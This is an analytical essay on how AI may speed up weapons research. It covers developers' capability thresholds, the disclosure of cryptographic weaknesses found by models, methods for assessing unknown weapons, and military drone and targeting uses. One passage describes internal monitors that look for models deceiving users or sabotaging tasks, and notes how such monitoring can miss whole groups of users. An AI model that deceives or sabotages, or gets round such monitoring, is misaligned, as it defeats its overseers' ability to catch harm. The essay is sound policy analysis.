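For comparison with a real target, Sandia National Laboratories' *Rapid Capabilities* reports that a team NNSA set up in 2025 aims to cut the time to field a new weapon from ten years to between three and five. The shares in this table are invented because nobody has published the real ones.

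| What becomes faster | Speed-up of the whole programme | New length of a ten-year programme |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the work, ten times | 1.4 | 7.3 years |
| 60% of the work, ten times | 2.2 | 4.6 years |
| 60% of the work, a hundred times | 2.5 | 4.1 years |
| 80% of the work, ten times | 3.6 | 2.8 years |
| 60% of the work ten times, the rest twice | 3.8 | 2.6 years |

Speeding up design a hundredfold instead of tenfold saves only about half a year. Even if design were instant, the programme would still take four years. To field a weapon in three years, NNSA would also have to shorten testing or production, which several of the Genesis challenges are meant to do.

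The same formula helps explain Aires Tide. A project can't become seven times faster if more than a seventh of the original time stays the same. Unless manufacturing was a very small part of the old schedule, some of the speedup must have come from the printer.

The formula assumes that the stages happen in sequence and don't affect each other, which isn't quite true of real programmes. Better simulations could rule out bad designs early, so fewer physical tests would be needed. Faster design could also slow testing down. The Department of Energy says its experimental facilities already have backlogs, and these would grow if scientists had ten promising designs to test instead of one.

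### Thresholds for automated research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. In version 3.0, from February 2026, the company named weapons development as one of the fields concerned but tested only AI research. It kept both points in version 3.4, from July. AI research is also the only field for which the company defines when the threshold applies.

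Anthropic has changed this definition. In February the threshold applied to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In July Anthropic replaced this with two conditions, either of which is enough:

- its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost
- AI progress is at least twice as fast as before, and automated research is plausibly a substantial cause

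For the second condition, Anthropic compares progress with the rate it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It also notes that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress. One reason is that only part of the work speeds up (Amdahl's law). If researchers do 60% of the work and become twice as fast, the work as a whole goes only 1/(0.4 + 0.3), or about 1.4, times as fast.

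The second condition would work fairly well for weapons research. The 2.2-fold speed-up in the example would meet it, even though 40% of the programme had not changed. The first condition would be a worse guide, because a model could replace every weapons designer and the programme could still have to wait years for tests and factories.

Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model reaches this threshold make a strong argument that no user of its products, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic's definition of catastrophe is broad enough that this recommendation could in principle cover a government customer whose weapons research undermined deterrence. But Anthropic does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, and a model on a government's isolated computers may not count as one of its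 products for this purpose.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. At the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model speeds up the development of new models about fivefold compared with 2024. Neither company is known to have a threshold for AI that speeds up weapons research.

### How a government could measure the acceleration

NNSA could get a much better estimate than the one for Aires Tide by measuring each stage separately. It would first use past programmes to work out how long design, testing, production and approval usually take. It would then give comparable design tasks to teams of its own scientists, randomly choosing which teams could use AI, and have independent reviewers check the results. The formula would turn these figures into a prediction for a whole programme.

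The prediction is useful mainly for comparison with how long the programme actually takes. If the prediction from the trials is 4.6 years and the programme takes nine, either the bottleneck is somewhere else or the trial tasks were easier than real ones. If it takes three, something besides faster design has helped, perhaps better printers, more staff or managers who accept more risk.

Turner's account suggests that getting every laboratory to share its design files is one bottleneck to include. This was a hard part for the Aires Tide team, and a better model would not necessarily fix it.

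A developer could run similar trials on unclassified engineering, such as satellites or civilian test vehicles, before licensing a model to a weapons laboratory. The results would provide some evidence about design work but little about warhead production. Only NNSA has the production data, and it has good reasons to keep the details secret, but it could still publish the overall speed-up and its method of calculation.

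### What is known about China

Less public evidence exists about Chinese military research with AI. In 2024, researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences and other institutes published a paper on ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool they had built on Meta's Llama. Chinese users also got help from Claude with electronic warfare and torpedo defence before Anthropic banned them. These cases show that Chinese researchers want such help, but not how much it sped up a whole weapons programme.

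China's weapons laboratories could also use Chinese open-weight models without any foreign company seeing what they do. Anthropic expects that AI may contribute to "geostrategically consequential breakthroughs", though its tests of simple drone software are weak evidence for that forecast.

### Whether faster research endangers deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. New technology threatens deterrence mainly by putting that ability in doubt, for example with sensors that could find submarines or defences that could stop most missiles. Making familiar warheads more quickly affects deterrence less, so speeding up the work at the US laboratories is not the most dangerous way to speed up weapons research.

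Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND warned in 2025 that very advanced AI might suddenly give one country a decisive new weapon, and that the race to build such AI could itself cause instability. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, argued the same year that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, including highly destructive technologies. In that case governments would have very little time to agree on limits.

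How long one country stays ahead depends on how quickly its rival gets comparable AI. Suppose two countries start the same ten-year programme, and one uses AI to finish in 4.6 years. If the other never gets comparable AI, the first has the weapon to itself for more than five years. If the other gets it after two years, and it speeds up all the remaining work by the same factor, the second country finishes after about 5.7 years and the first country's lead shrinks to about a year. Both countries then have the weapon within six years instead of ten, which may be safer than a long monopoly but leaves less time for arms control.

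Williams denies that the United States is in an arms race with Russia or China, and describes the competition as a "capabilities race" in science and manufacturing. On this view, a rival has less reason to introduce a new kind of nuclear weapon if the United States could quickly field its own in response. The argument is coherent, but it works only if rivals believe that the United States would wait for them to go first. They have reason to doubt this, because Williams also wants to develop weapons beyond those already planned.

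Another reply is that weapons programmes are too slow for AI to change the balance suddenly. Williams doubts that anything will fully overcome the engineering demands of thermonuclear warheads, which take years to develop. Physical testing is a lasting obstacle, but slow procurement is a much less reliable one because governments can reform it. In GovCIO Media's *NNSA Chief Warns AI Race Demands Government Move Faster*, Williams says that the government "can no longer have a five to seven year procurement cycle".

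Nuclear warhead development may also be the weapons work that AI speeds up least. Electronic warfare and drone guidance consist largely of software, so AI could affect a much larger share of the work. If AI made 90% of the work in such a programme ten times faster, the whole programme would run 5.3 times faster.

Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, is less alarmed. He told Scientific American that "AI is just another way of doing computers", which weapons designers have used for decades. That history is somewhat reassuring, because each new generation of supercomputers sped up design without overturning deterrence. But supercomputers mainly sped up calculations. A language model can also write the code, choose which simulations to run and draft the safety documents, so it can speed up more of the programme at once.

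Another argument is that democracies need to stay ahead. Los Alamos's director, Thom Mason, calls the OpenAI partnership important for keeping America's competitive advantage, and Anthropic wants democracies to keep their lead in AI chips. If American laboratories gave up these models, China's would probably not do the same, and most people in democracies would rather their own government had the advantage. This is a good reason to keep up with rivals but a weaker reason to go as fast as possible, because a large lead that makes one country feel safer may frighten the country behind it. Comparisons with the 1940s can encourage such a race. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

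A lead also lasts only until rivals steal or copy what produced it. Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who used to work at Livermore, suggests spending part of the Genesis money on cybersecurity and countermeasures against dangerous discoveries. Both would be worth funding whether or not the United States is in a race.

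## How to assess weapons that do not exist yet

In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery firm, reported an experiment with a program they normally used to design medicines. The program proposed molecules and gave lower scores to those likely to be poisonous. The researchers reversed that part of the scoring so that the program searched for poisons, and it proposed about 40,000 candidates in under six hours.

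Some of the molecules were known chemical-warfare agents, and others were new ones that the program predicted to be even more toxic, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer drug design. The firm did not make or test any of them. It published the result as a warning and withheld the operational details.

### What the reversed drug search showed

The experiment showed that someone could easily use a tool for designing medicines to design poisons instead, and that it would produce many candidates. It did not show that the new molecules were as toxic as predicted. The candidates included known weapons, which is some evidence that the predictions weren't worthless, but most medicines designed by computer fail in the laboratory, and most of these poisons might have failed too.

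The figure of 40,000 is therefore a poor measure of the danger. If one candidate in a thousand worked as predicted, the list would contain 40 real weapons. An attacker would still have to pick them out from 39,960 failures, make one, and find a way to use it.

Medicines and poisons are hard to separate because both work by changing what happens in the body. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of a blood-pressure drug developed from snake venom. A safeguard that blocked all work on toxins would also block such research.

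Several AI developers have since set thresholds for novel chemical or biological weapons, though it is unclear how much the experiment influenced them. These thresholds apply to frontier models, so they would not have covered the firm's program, which was a specialist tool. No one is publicly known to have made a weapon from such a search.

### New weapons of a known kind, and new kinds of weapon

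A toxin that nobody has made before still belongs to a known class. Specialists already understand roughly how toxins harm people and what protects against them. The treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons define them largely by purpose rather than by a closed list, so the bans also cover new weapons of these kinds.

A new class of weapon works on a principle that no existing weapon uses. Nuclear weapons were the main example of the last century. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs in August 1945. A committee listing the world's most dangerous weapons in 1937 would have had no reason to include nuclear weapons. It is not always clear whether a weapon belongs to a new class. A swarm of drones that chooses its own targets combines familiar parts, but defending against it may require a new kind of defense.

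A test needs a task, a way to score the answers, and a score that counts as too high. A developer can supply all three for an attack on a city's water pumps. For a new toxin, it can at least ask toxicologists to judge a model's proposals. For an unknown class of weapon, it has no specific task to set and no experts to ask. It could tell the model to invent a weapon that nobody has thought of, and the model would probably produce many ideas, but sometimes the only way to find out whether an idea works is to build the weapon.

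A fixed list of threats therefore can't cover unknown classes of weapon, however carefully the developer tests everything on it. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to Anthropic's August Risk Report when discussing AI systems that act against their developers. Anthropic describes eight ways this could cause a catastrophe and argues that each is unlikely. He replies that success against eight listed threats is good evidence about unlisted ones only if the developer had not prepared specifically for those eight. Similarly, a classifier that Anthropic built to stop biological weapons could work very well against them and still miss a different kind of weapon.

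### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic's higher weapons threshold covers new chemical and biological weapons, which are new weapons within known classes. The company reworded the threshold in May 2026. This table compares the April wording, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), with the July wording, from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

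| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who the model helps | Threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" them | "Functionally substitute" for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds |
| Compared with what | Not stated | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
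| Possible harm | "Far beyond" that of COVID-19 | Comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19 |

The change altered the threshold itself, although, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic called it a clarification and not a substantive revision. A model now has to give more help to reach the threshold, but the weapon no longer has to be as destructive. For example, a model that greatly speeds up a team's work without replacing its leading specialist could have met the old condition on help but would not meet the new one.

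The new wording sets a more definite test. Nearly any capable model "helps" a scientist, and people can disagree about whether the help is significant. It is easier to determine whether a team could manage without a particular kind of specialist. Evaluators could study this directly by giving harmless stand-in tasks to teams with the specialist and to teams with the model instead.

But Anthropic changed the wording while its assessment of its models was also changing. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups seeking novel weapons, and rated the risk as low, with substantial uncertainty. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that by August the company thought its models might give significant uplift to the relevant groups, but judged that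 they did not meet the new threshold. The models might not have crossed the old threshold either, because it also required harm far beyond that of COVID-19, so outsiders can't tell whether the rewording made a difference.

Critics also question the reliance on scarce experts. Mowshowitz accepts a model replacing a specialist as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published in December 2025, before the change, Brent and McKelvey warned that assessments can create a false sense of security if they rely on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly can't get from written instructions. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to make an explosive. If determined people can acquire such skill more easily than developers assume, a shortage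 of experts is a weaker barrier, and a model could be dangerous well before it can replace an expert.

State programmes are another difficulty. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active chemical and biological weapons programmes, and that advances in biotechnology "could lead to novel biological threats". Some of those states presumably already employ the specialists, and a model might help those specialists work much faster without replacing any of them.

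Outsiders have begun to examine how Anthropic applies the threshold. The company concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released in September, could not replace the specialists. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that this conclusion depends heavily on labor-intensive human evaluations. The newest automated test MCNAIR could find for this threshold was from May. Human evaluations are probably better evidence than automated ones here, but they are slow, and Anthropic releases a new model every few weeks.

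If a model reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to apply its existing protections to a wider range of uses. It also plans to identify the most worrying ways of making such weapons and to advise policymakers on how to detect them early. A model that invented a weapon other than a chemical or biological one would not trigger these measures.

### What happened when two models found weaknesses in cryptography

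Developers have already had to decide what to do with a dangerous discovery by an unreleased model, although the discovery was not a weapon. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The weaknesses already existed because they come from the mathematics of these methods.

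The two companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to make public and when. They have not named any algorithm or disclosed their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and began strengthening safeguards to keep the models from helping customers develop new attacks. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for encryption that can resist quantum computers. Both will move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

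Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company seems to have published its findings except when they endangered someone, which is a sensible but limited rule.

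The limited disclosure in December left people unsure how serious the weaknesses were. The US government published two notices on 2 December, three days before the companies' statement. In one, three federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Bitcoin's owners could not tell whether the weaknesses affected the mathematics behind its signatures, and its price rose and fell again within hours of the companies' statement. The Rupture Brief is more worried that two companies and a few officials now know where the internet's protection fails.

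The case is a partly encouraging model for handling new weapons, because two competing companies found something dangerous before release, told the government and withheld the details. But both deliberately test their models' cryptographic abilities, so they were looking for this kind of problem. They found an unknown weakness in a known field, which is closer to a new toxin than to a new class of weapon.

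Cryptographic results are also easier to check than ideas for new weapons. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post about the July findings, explains that when an attack breaks a system completely, anyone can run the code and see that it works. Subtler results need a formal proof, and often human experts to confirm that the proof addresses the right claim. Testing a proposed weapon may require a laboratory or a test range, and building the weapon to test it would create the thing the developer feared.

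Defenders of computer systems could also switch to the newer standards, which already existed, so they could act on a warning without details. Someone who learned that a new kind of weapon was possible might have no defence to switch to. In that case, a public warning could help attackers more than anyone else, because they would learn that the weapon was worth searching for.

### Tests of general scientific ability

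Although developers can't test for an unknown weapon, they can test whether a model has the scientific ability to invent one. When Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, it suggested that a model's ability to advance AI might be an early sign that it could automate research in other fields. Current models can already do much of this work.

Anthropic has begun to examine the other fields. According to Mowshowitz, its August report covers robotics, biotechnology, energy, semiconductors, weapons development, neurotechnology and nanotechnology, and mostly finds that it is too early to see a large effect. The evidence is thin. For example, the estimate that AI speeds up robotics research by 10% came from one person the company interviewed.

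The main weakness of a general test is that it can't distinguish a model that will invent a weapon from one that will invent a battery. Every strong new model would trigger a warning, and the developer still wouldn't know what to block. Tests also stop being informative once models do too well on them. The Next Web reports that this has happened to Anthropic's clearest measures of its models' research ability.

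General tests may still help a developer decide where to look first. Mowshowitz expects most fields to speed up later than AI research, though narrow areas such as mathematics may be an exception. The cryptographic discoveries fit that exception, since a model can do mathematics without a laboratory. New dangers from software or mathematics will probably appear before those that someone has to build physically.

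### Panels of experts who imagine new threats

A developer could instead look for the missing threats by asking a panel of physicists, engineers, doctors and military planners to describe weapons that AI might make possible. It could then turn the most plausible ideas into tests. Meta already holds workshops of roughly this kind. Developers could also use such a panel to carry out the search for further risks that the EU's Code of Practice requires.

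Panels can also estimate how much they have missed, using a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose two panels work separately and each lists 20 threats, with ten threats on both lists. The second panel found half of what the first had found, so it probably found about half of everything there was to find. That gives:

estimated total = (20 × 20) / 10 = 40

The panels have named 30 different threats between them, which leaves about ten that neither thought of. If only four threats were on both lists, the estimated total would be 100, including 64 that neither panel named.

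This estimate would be too low with real experts. They read the same journals and watch the same films, so their lists would overlap more than those of independent panels. The method also counts only threats that somebody on a panel could have thought of. The main weakness of panels is that people tend to imagine variations on what they know. Lists from weapons experts in 1937, for example, would have overlapped a great deal and still missed the atomic bomb.

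If a panel thought of a practical new weapon, publishing the idea would save an attacker the hardest step, and future models might learn it from the public web. But if the developer keeps the panel's list secret, outsiders can't tell whether the panel did serious work, much as they can't check the indicators behind Anthropic's nuclear classifier.

A developer could publish how it chose the panel, how many threats the members named and how much their lists overlapped, without describing any of the threats. It could show the full list to a few cleared reviewers. Anthropic's plan to share the most worrying routes to novel chemical and biological weapons with policymakers is similar, but covers only known classes of weapon.

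### Looking at what unreleased models discover

Developers use their strongest models internally, sometimes for months before release and sometimes without ever releasing them. Anthropic's August report describes an internal model, Model 2, that the company does not plan to release. According to The Next Web, it is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 but has not gone through all of Anthropic's pre-release tests. The developer would have the first chance to notice if such a model produced a dangerous discovery.

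The hard part of assessing a new kind of weapon is noticing that a model has found one. Anthropic runs automated monitors over much of its internal model use, and staff read about 50 of the most worrying sessions a week. By Mowshowitz's account, the monitors look for misbehaviour by the model, such as deceiving the user or sabotaging a task. They would not flag a model that honestly did what a researcher asked and found a new kind of weapon along the way. Mowshowitz wants the monitors also to flag anything they can't interpret. That would probably catch more surprises, but it would also give staff many more false alarms to read.

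The monitors can also miss whole groups of users. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped the system from recording flagged conversations. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything the contractors had written across about 133 million exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 conversations, all but 62 of which came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

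That search is reassuring about biology because the company told the model to look for harmful biological content. It provides almost no evidence about anything else. A developer can search old conversations once it knows what to look for, but it cannot search for an unknown class of weapon until somebody recognises the first example.

### Rules for disclosure

In December, Anthropic and OpenAI worked out with officials what to disclose. A rule agreed in advance could specify whom a developer must tell about a dangerous discovery, how quickly, and who decides what the public may know.

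Anthropic's rules for its Risk Reports are a partial precedent. The company must disclose any removals from the public version and try to explain them briefly. At least 200 employees must see the full text. An outside reviewer must examine the removals if they are significant and the report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research. In other cases, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, can ask for an outside review, but by August it had not done so. A similar rule for discoveries would at least let the public know that a developer was withholding something.

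Such a rule, however, would have to define what developers must report. A list of weapons would again leave out unknown classes. A broad definition, such as any finding that could let a small group kill many people, would cover them, but the company would decide which findings qualify, and it might prefer not to recognise one that could delay a product.

Deciding whom to tell is just as difficult. The National Security Agency protects American communications and also breaks foreign ones, so it could have reasons to fix a weakness and reasons to leave it unfixed. A government that learned of a new weapon might build it, especially now that states use AI to speed up weapons research. Telling several governments would make it harder for one to gain an advantage in secret, but each additional government would increase the chance of a leak.

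## Should frontier assessments cover conventional military capabilities?

Drones, missiles and targeting software are familiar enough for developers to test what models can contribute to them, which is impossible for weapons that don't exist yet. Anthropic has already done some of this testing. Supporters of making it routine argue that the usual list of risks leaves out the military uses of AI that already kill people. Opponents reply that testing effort is scarce, that much military work is lawful, and that states would do this work even without a frontier model.

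### "Mind the Gap" and the argument about personal data

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) makes the fullest case for wider coverage. It argues that attention to hypothetical CBRN weapons has hidden present uses of AI in intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). Its main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, Israeli systems that used personal data to help select targets in Gaza and, according to the paper, contributed to a heavy civilian death toll. Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* reports that the publication +972 found Lavender had an error rate of nearly 10%. *Mind the Gap* presents these systems, which are not general-purpose models like Claude, as a precedent for what armies may do with such models.

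Their argument about personal data has five steps:

1. Developers train commercial models on personal data, which they scrape from the web or buy from data brokers.
2. This data has military value, because an army that knows people's contacts and habits can choose whom to watch or attack.
3. A model retains some of its training data, and an attacker can extract it by questioning the model, without having its parameters.
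4. Methods for making a model "unlearn" data are unreliable and can even help an attacker reconstruct what the developer tried to remove.
5. Hostile states can therefore use commercial models to find and target people whose data the models learned. Limits on computing power, or on publishing a model's parameters, don't prevent this.

Khlaaf and colleagues want policymakers to consider removing personal data from training sets and separating military AI from commercial models. Separation would also protect the armed forces, because an enemy can plant misleading material on web pages that commercial developers use for training. An army that built its own model could record where all its data came from. But Khlaaf and colleagues concede that a military-only model would still make mistakes and could still leak what it had learned.

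The claim that personal data matters for targeting is well supported. Whittaker told Defense One that Ukraine can't build a system like Lavender partly because it lacks detailed surveillance data on Russia's population.

The link to training data is weaker. In Anthropic's tests, the models located people from photographs and posts that the testers supplied, and the Iran-linked user had Claude collect new public data on US warships. Removing personal data from the training sets probably would not have prevented either. Anthropic found no sign that its models had memorised the users in one test, but the dataset had codes in place of usernames, so this is weak evidence about whether models have memorised people by name. Stronger privacy law, which Whittaker also wants, would address more of the danger because it would limit what an attacker can buy and feed into a model.

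Separating military from commercial models would also not stop an armed group from using an ordinary chatbot. The Pentagon is moving away from this separation by using military-tuned versions of commercial models.

Adding targeting to developers' safety frameworks would address only part of this criticism. The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and West work, holds that nobody can properly evaluate a military AI system "in the abstract", apart from a particular use. A developer's pre-release test is abstract in this sense. The institute also thinks the lack of evidence that these systems are safe is a strong reason for a moratorium on military uses, which would go much further than expanding a safety framework.

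### Harm that adds up, and tests as early warning

Harm can also build up from attacks that are each too small to count under the developers' frameworks. Russia's Molniya drone, for example, began as a garage project built from foam and plywood, at a reported cost of about $300 each. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a CSIS report (Bondar, 2026), reports about 2,200 launches of one version in September 2025.

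Suppose, using invented percentages, that better guidance software raised the share of such drones that hit their targets from 20% to 25%. There would be 110 more hits a month, or 1,320 a year. If each hit killed one person, the additional deaths in a year would approach the "thousands" of deaths or grave injuries that OpenAI calls severe, although no single attack would come close.

This argument is hard to limit. Better batteries and more reliable trucks also make an army deadlier, but few people would want AI developers to set thresholds for help with those. Cumulative harm is a good reason for coverage only when a model contributes a large share of the improvement, and no one has measured that share for drones.

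Early warning is a more modest reason to test. Anthropic says it will keep monitoring its own models as a sign of what is coming, and that it wants tests for other military fields where sensing and control software matters, such as space and undersea warfare. If open-weight models catch up, today's scores for the best closed models roughly indicate what anyone will be able to run later. Governments could use the time before then to improve defences against drones or train police.

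Anthropic's tests have so far come after the misuse, so they have given warning late. The tests would be more useful if the company ran them on every major model and said beforehand which results would concern it.

### Severity, and the states that don't need the help

The case against wider coverage starts from the view that testing effort should go where one event could kill thousands. OpenAI applies this reasoning even among the risks it tracks. It treats biological and chemical weapons as one category, but it prioritises biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category because biological weapons could do more damage. A company that limits its chemical testing will be reluctant to spend its experts' time on drones. One engineered pathogen could kill more people than any plausible bombing, which is a sound reason to test biology first.

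It is a much weaker reason for not testing drone software at all. This testing mainly requires engineers, not virologists, and once a company has built a simulator, it can use it to test each new model without recruiting volunteers or opening a laboratory.

Opponents of wider coverage can also point out that states build these weapons without frontier models. The V2U, a small Russian attack drone, is good evidence for this. According to Bondar, Ukrainian specialists found modems for contact with an operator in V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025, but those intercepted in October and November had no communication equipment. The drone finds and selects targets using a small image-recognition network that runs on a commercial Nvidia chip. Bondar concludes that Russia has probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon, and gives no indication that a frontier model was involved.

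The evidence comes largely from Russia's war in Ukraine, and some of it is ambiguous. In one reported incident, seven V2U drones left their planned mission after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. Bondar treats this as a group decision by the drones. But the incident happened in May 2025, when V2Us probably still carried modems, so an operator may have intervened.

Even if Bondar is right about the V2U, the drone shows only that a state with engineers and factories can do without a frontier model. It doesn't show whether a model would save such a state time, or how the V2U's programmers wrote their code. Bondar also reports that Russian developers adapt open-weight models such as Llama and DeepSeek for military use, so they evidently find language models useful. Another Russian company, Kronshtadt, had promoted drone swarms since 2021 without any sign of fielding one.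 Its failure had several causes, including sanctions and debt, but it shows that state backing doesn't guarantee working software.

AI assistance to smaller groups could meet OpenAI's "net new" criterion, because the criterion depends on what a particular "threat actor" could do without frontier AI. Russia's drone programme probably would not meet it, but a cell in Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers might.

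### Lawful users, published tests and blocked engineers

Another objection is that no neutral threshold can exist for weapons that most countries buy lawfully. Anthropic, for example, has both offered help with military drones and banned people for seeking it. The Decoder's *Anthropic pitched Claude for Pentagon drone swarm competition* reports that in early 2026 the company entered a $100 million contest with a plan for Claude to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a drone swarm. Humans would have supervised the swarm, and Claude would not have chosen targets. Anthropic did not win. A few months later, it banned a Russian team that was using Claude to write coordination software for a drone swarm.

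The two projects had different users and different levels of planned drone autonomy, but both required some of the same skill from the model. A test can measure that skill without settling who may use it. In biology, Anthropic offers the most sensitive capabilities only to users it has vetted, but a test score can't determine which countries' arms engineers should pass such vetting.

Peter Asaro, who studies the ethics of autonomous weapons, told Scientific American that the usual definition of such weapons leaves out systems like Lavender and Gospel, which reportedly produce long lists of targets for a human to approve. A developer that tested only for weapons that attack without human approval would miss such systems, which may be the more common military use of language models.

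Publishing tests can also help attackers. A detailed account of how a model solved a weapons problem could teach them how to do it, and a ranking shows them which model to use. Anthropic suspects that its models would locate people more accurately with unrestricted web searches and several rounds of work on each person, but says it wants to be cautious about "if and how" to investigate this. It has held back from this test partly because of what the test might reveal or how it might affect the people in it.

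A developer could leave out the riskiest experiments, give the details of the rest to a government and publish only a summary. But outsiders couldn't then check the work, just as they can't check the work on the nuclear classifier.

Broad safeguards would also block harmless engineering. Bondar gives the example of ZALA Aero, a Russian company that makes both civilian drones and the Lancet attack drone. Its civilian drones use software to inspect pipelines and spot wildfires, and the Lancet seems to use the same software in its final approach. A classifier that blocked such code would also block firefighters' suppliers and people who build defences against drones. A classifier can't detect users' intentions well enough to separate these users from weapon makers, as Anthropic found in biology.

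But this is an objection to blocking, and a developer can test an ability without blocking it. Better tests could help Anthropic narrow its weapons classifiers by showing which kinds of help matter and which are already widely available.

### Disputed facts, and how to settle them

Much of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact.

Nobody has published a controlled trial of how much uplift frontier models give people doing conventional weapons work. The existing evidence consists of misuse cases with no comparison group, tests of models working alone, and small experiments with harmless robots.

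A trial could use a harmless task, such as programming a drone to land on a moving cart. It should include experienced engineers as well as beginners, because the people in Anthropic's cases were mostly specialists. The comparison group should also have AI because, as Anthropic and Andon Labs point out, working without it is less and less typical of software engineering. The fairest trial would therefore compare people using a new frontier model with people using the best open-weight model.

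The smaller the effect researchers want to detect, the larger such a trial must be. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), they would need about 40 teams in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from 20% to 50%, and about 290 to detect a rise from 20% to 30%. A developer could therefore use a fairly small trial to find out whether the uplift is very large, but would struggle to rule out a modest uplift.

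Anthropic thinks a shortage of materials will still hold back many groups, and calls working out whether AI helps them overcome it "a critical task for future research". How much materials limit attackers surely varies by weapon. A ballistic missile needs specialised parts and fuel, while volunteers in garages made the first Molniya drones. But those volunteers lived in a country that wanted them to succeed, whereas a terrorist cell would have to buy parts and practise without attracting police attention.

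Researchers could add this question to the uplift trial by giving half the teams a finished drone and the other half a budget for parts. If AI helped only the teams with a finished drone, hardware would be the main obstacle. Researchers could also check the result against police files on failed plots, if investigators recorded whether each plot failed for lack of materials, skill, secrecy or nerve.

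Open-weight models may make safeguards moot for easy tasks. Blocking help with drops on a stationary target achieves little if the open-weight Kimi K3 can usually manage them too. On harder tasks, such as hitting a moving car, the best Claude model was well ahead of Kimi K3, so safeguards may still matter there.

A case from biology offers some evidence that blocking dangerous work on stronger models can reduce the help people get, even when they can switch to weaker ones. Anthropic describes a researcher outside the US who was planning work on dangerous bird flu viruses. Its classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using two of the company's weakest models, which Anthropic estimates gave mainly clerical help. However, Anthropic was judging its own safeguards, and the researcher may also have used other companies' models.

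The most useful measurement would be how long open-weight models take to match a closed model's weapons capabilities. An independent group could run the same weapons tests on each major open-weight model, after specialists had tuned it for the task as a serious attacker would. If open-weight models matched a closed model's score after nine months, safeguards on the closed model would have delayed other users' access to that ability by about nine months. Whether the delay justifies hindering legitimate engineers would remain a matter of judgement.

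The record is mixed on whether listing a domain changes what a company does. Anthropic built weapons classifiers even though it had no threshold for conventional weapons. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the company judged Mythos and Fable 5 to have reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the higher one, and added protections for both. A company can evidently act before a model reaches a threshold.

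A company can also draw a line and then pay little attention to it. The blog post *Smokey this is not Nam or already over the red line* complains that AI companies "aren't even pretending chemical weapons count". This is an exaggeration, because Anthropic publishes chemical evaluations, but OpenAI's decision to prioritize biological tests partly supports the complaint. Companies can also change their lists. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, notes that the company has always been able to revise its commitments.

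Researchers could study what happened after companies changed their lists of risks, since they can't assign policies to companies at random. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025, Google DeepMind added manipulation, and Anthropic dropped nuclear weapons. For each change, researchers could count published tests, new safeguards and delayed releases in the year before and the year after, and compare these counts with those at companies that made no change. With so few cases, the result would be suggestive at best. Companies also tend to list the risks they already worry about, so researchers may credit listing for work the companies would have done anyway.

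### Comparing the practical options

| Option | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full threshold | Commit a developer in advance to act on a test result | Nobody has the uplift data needed to set it well |
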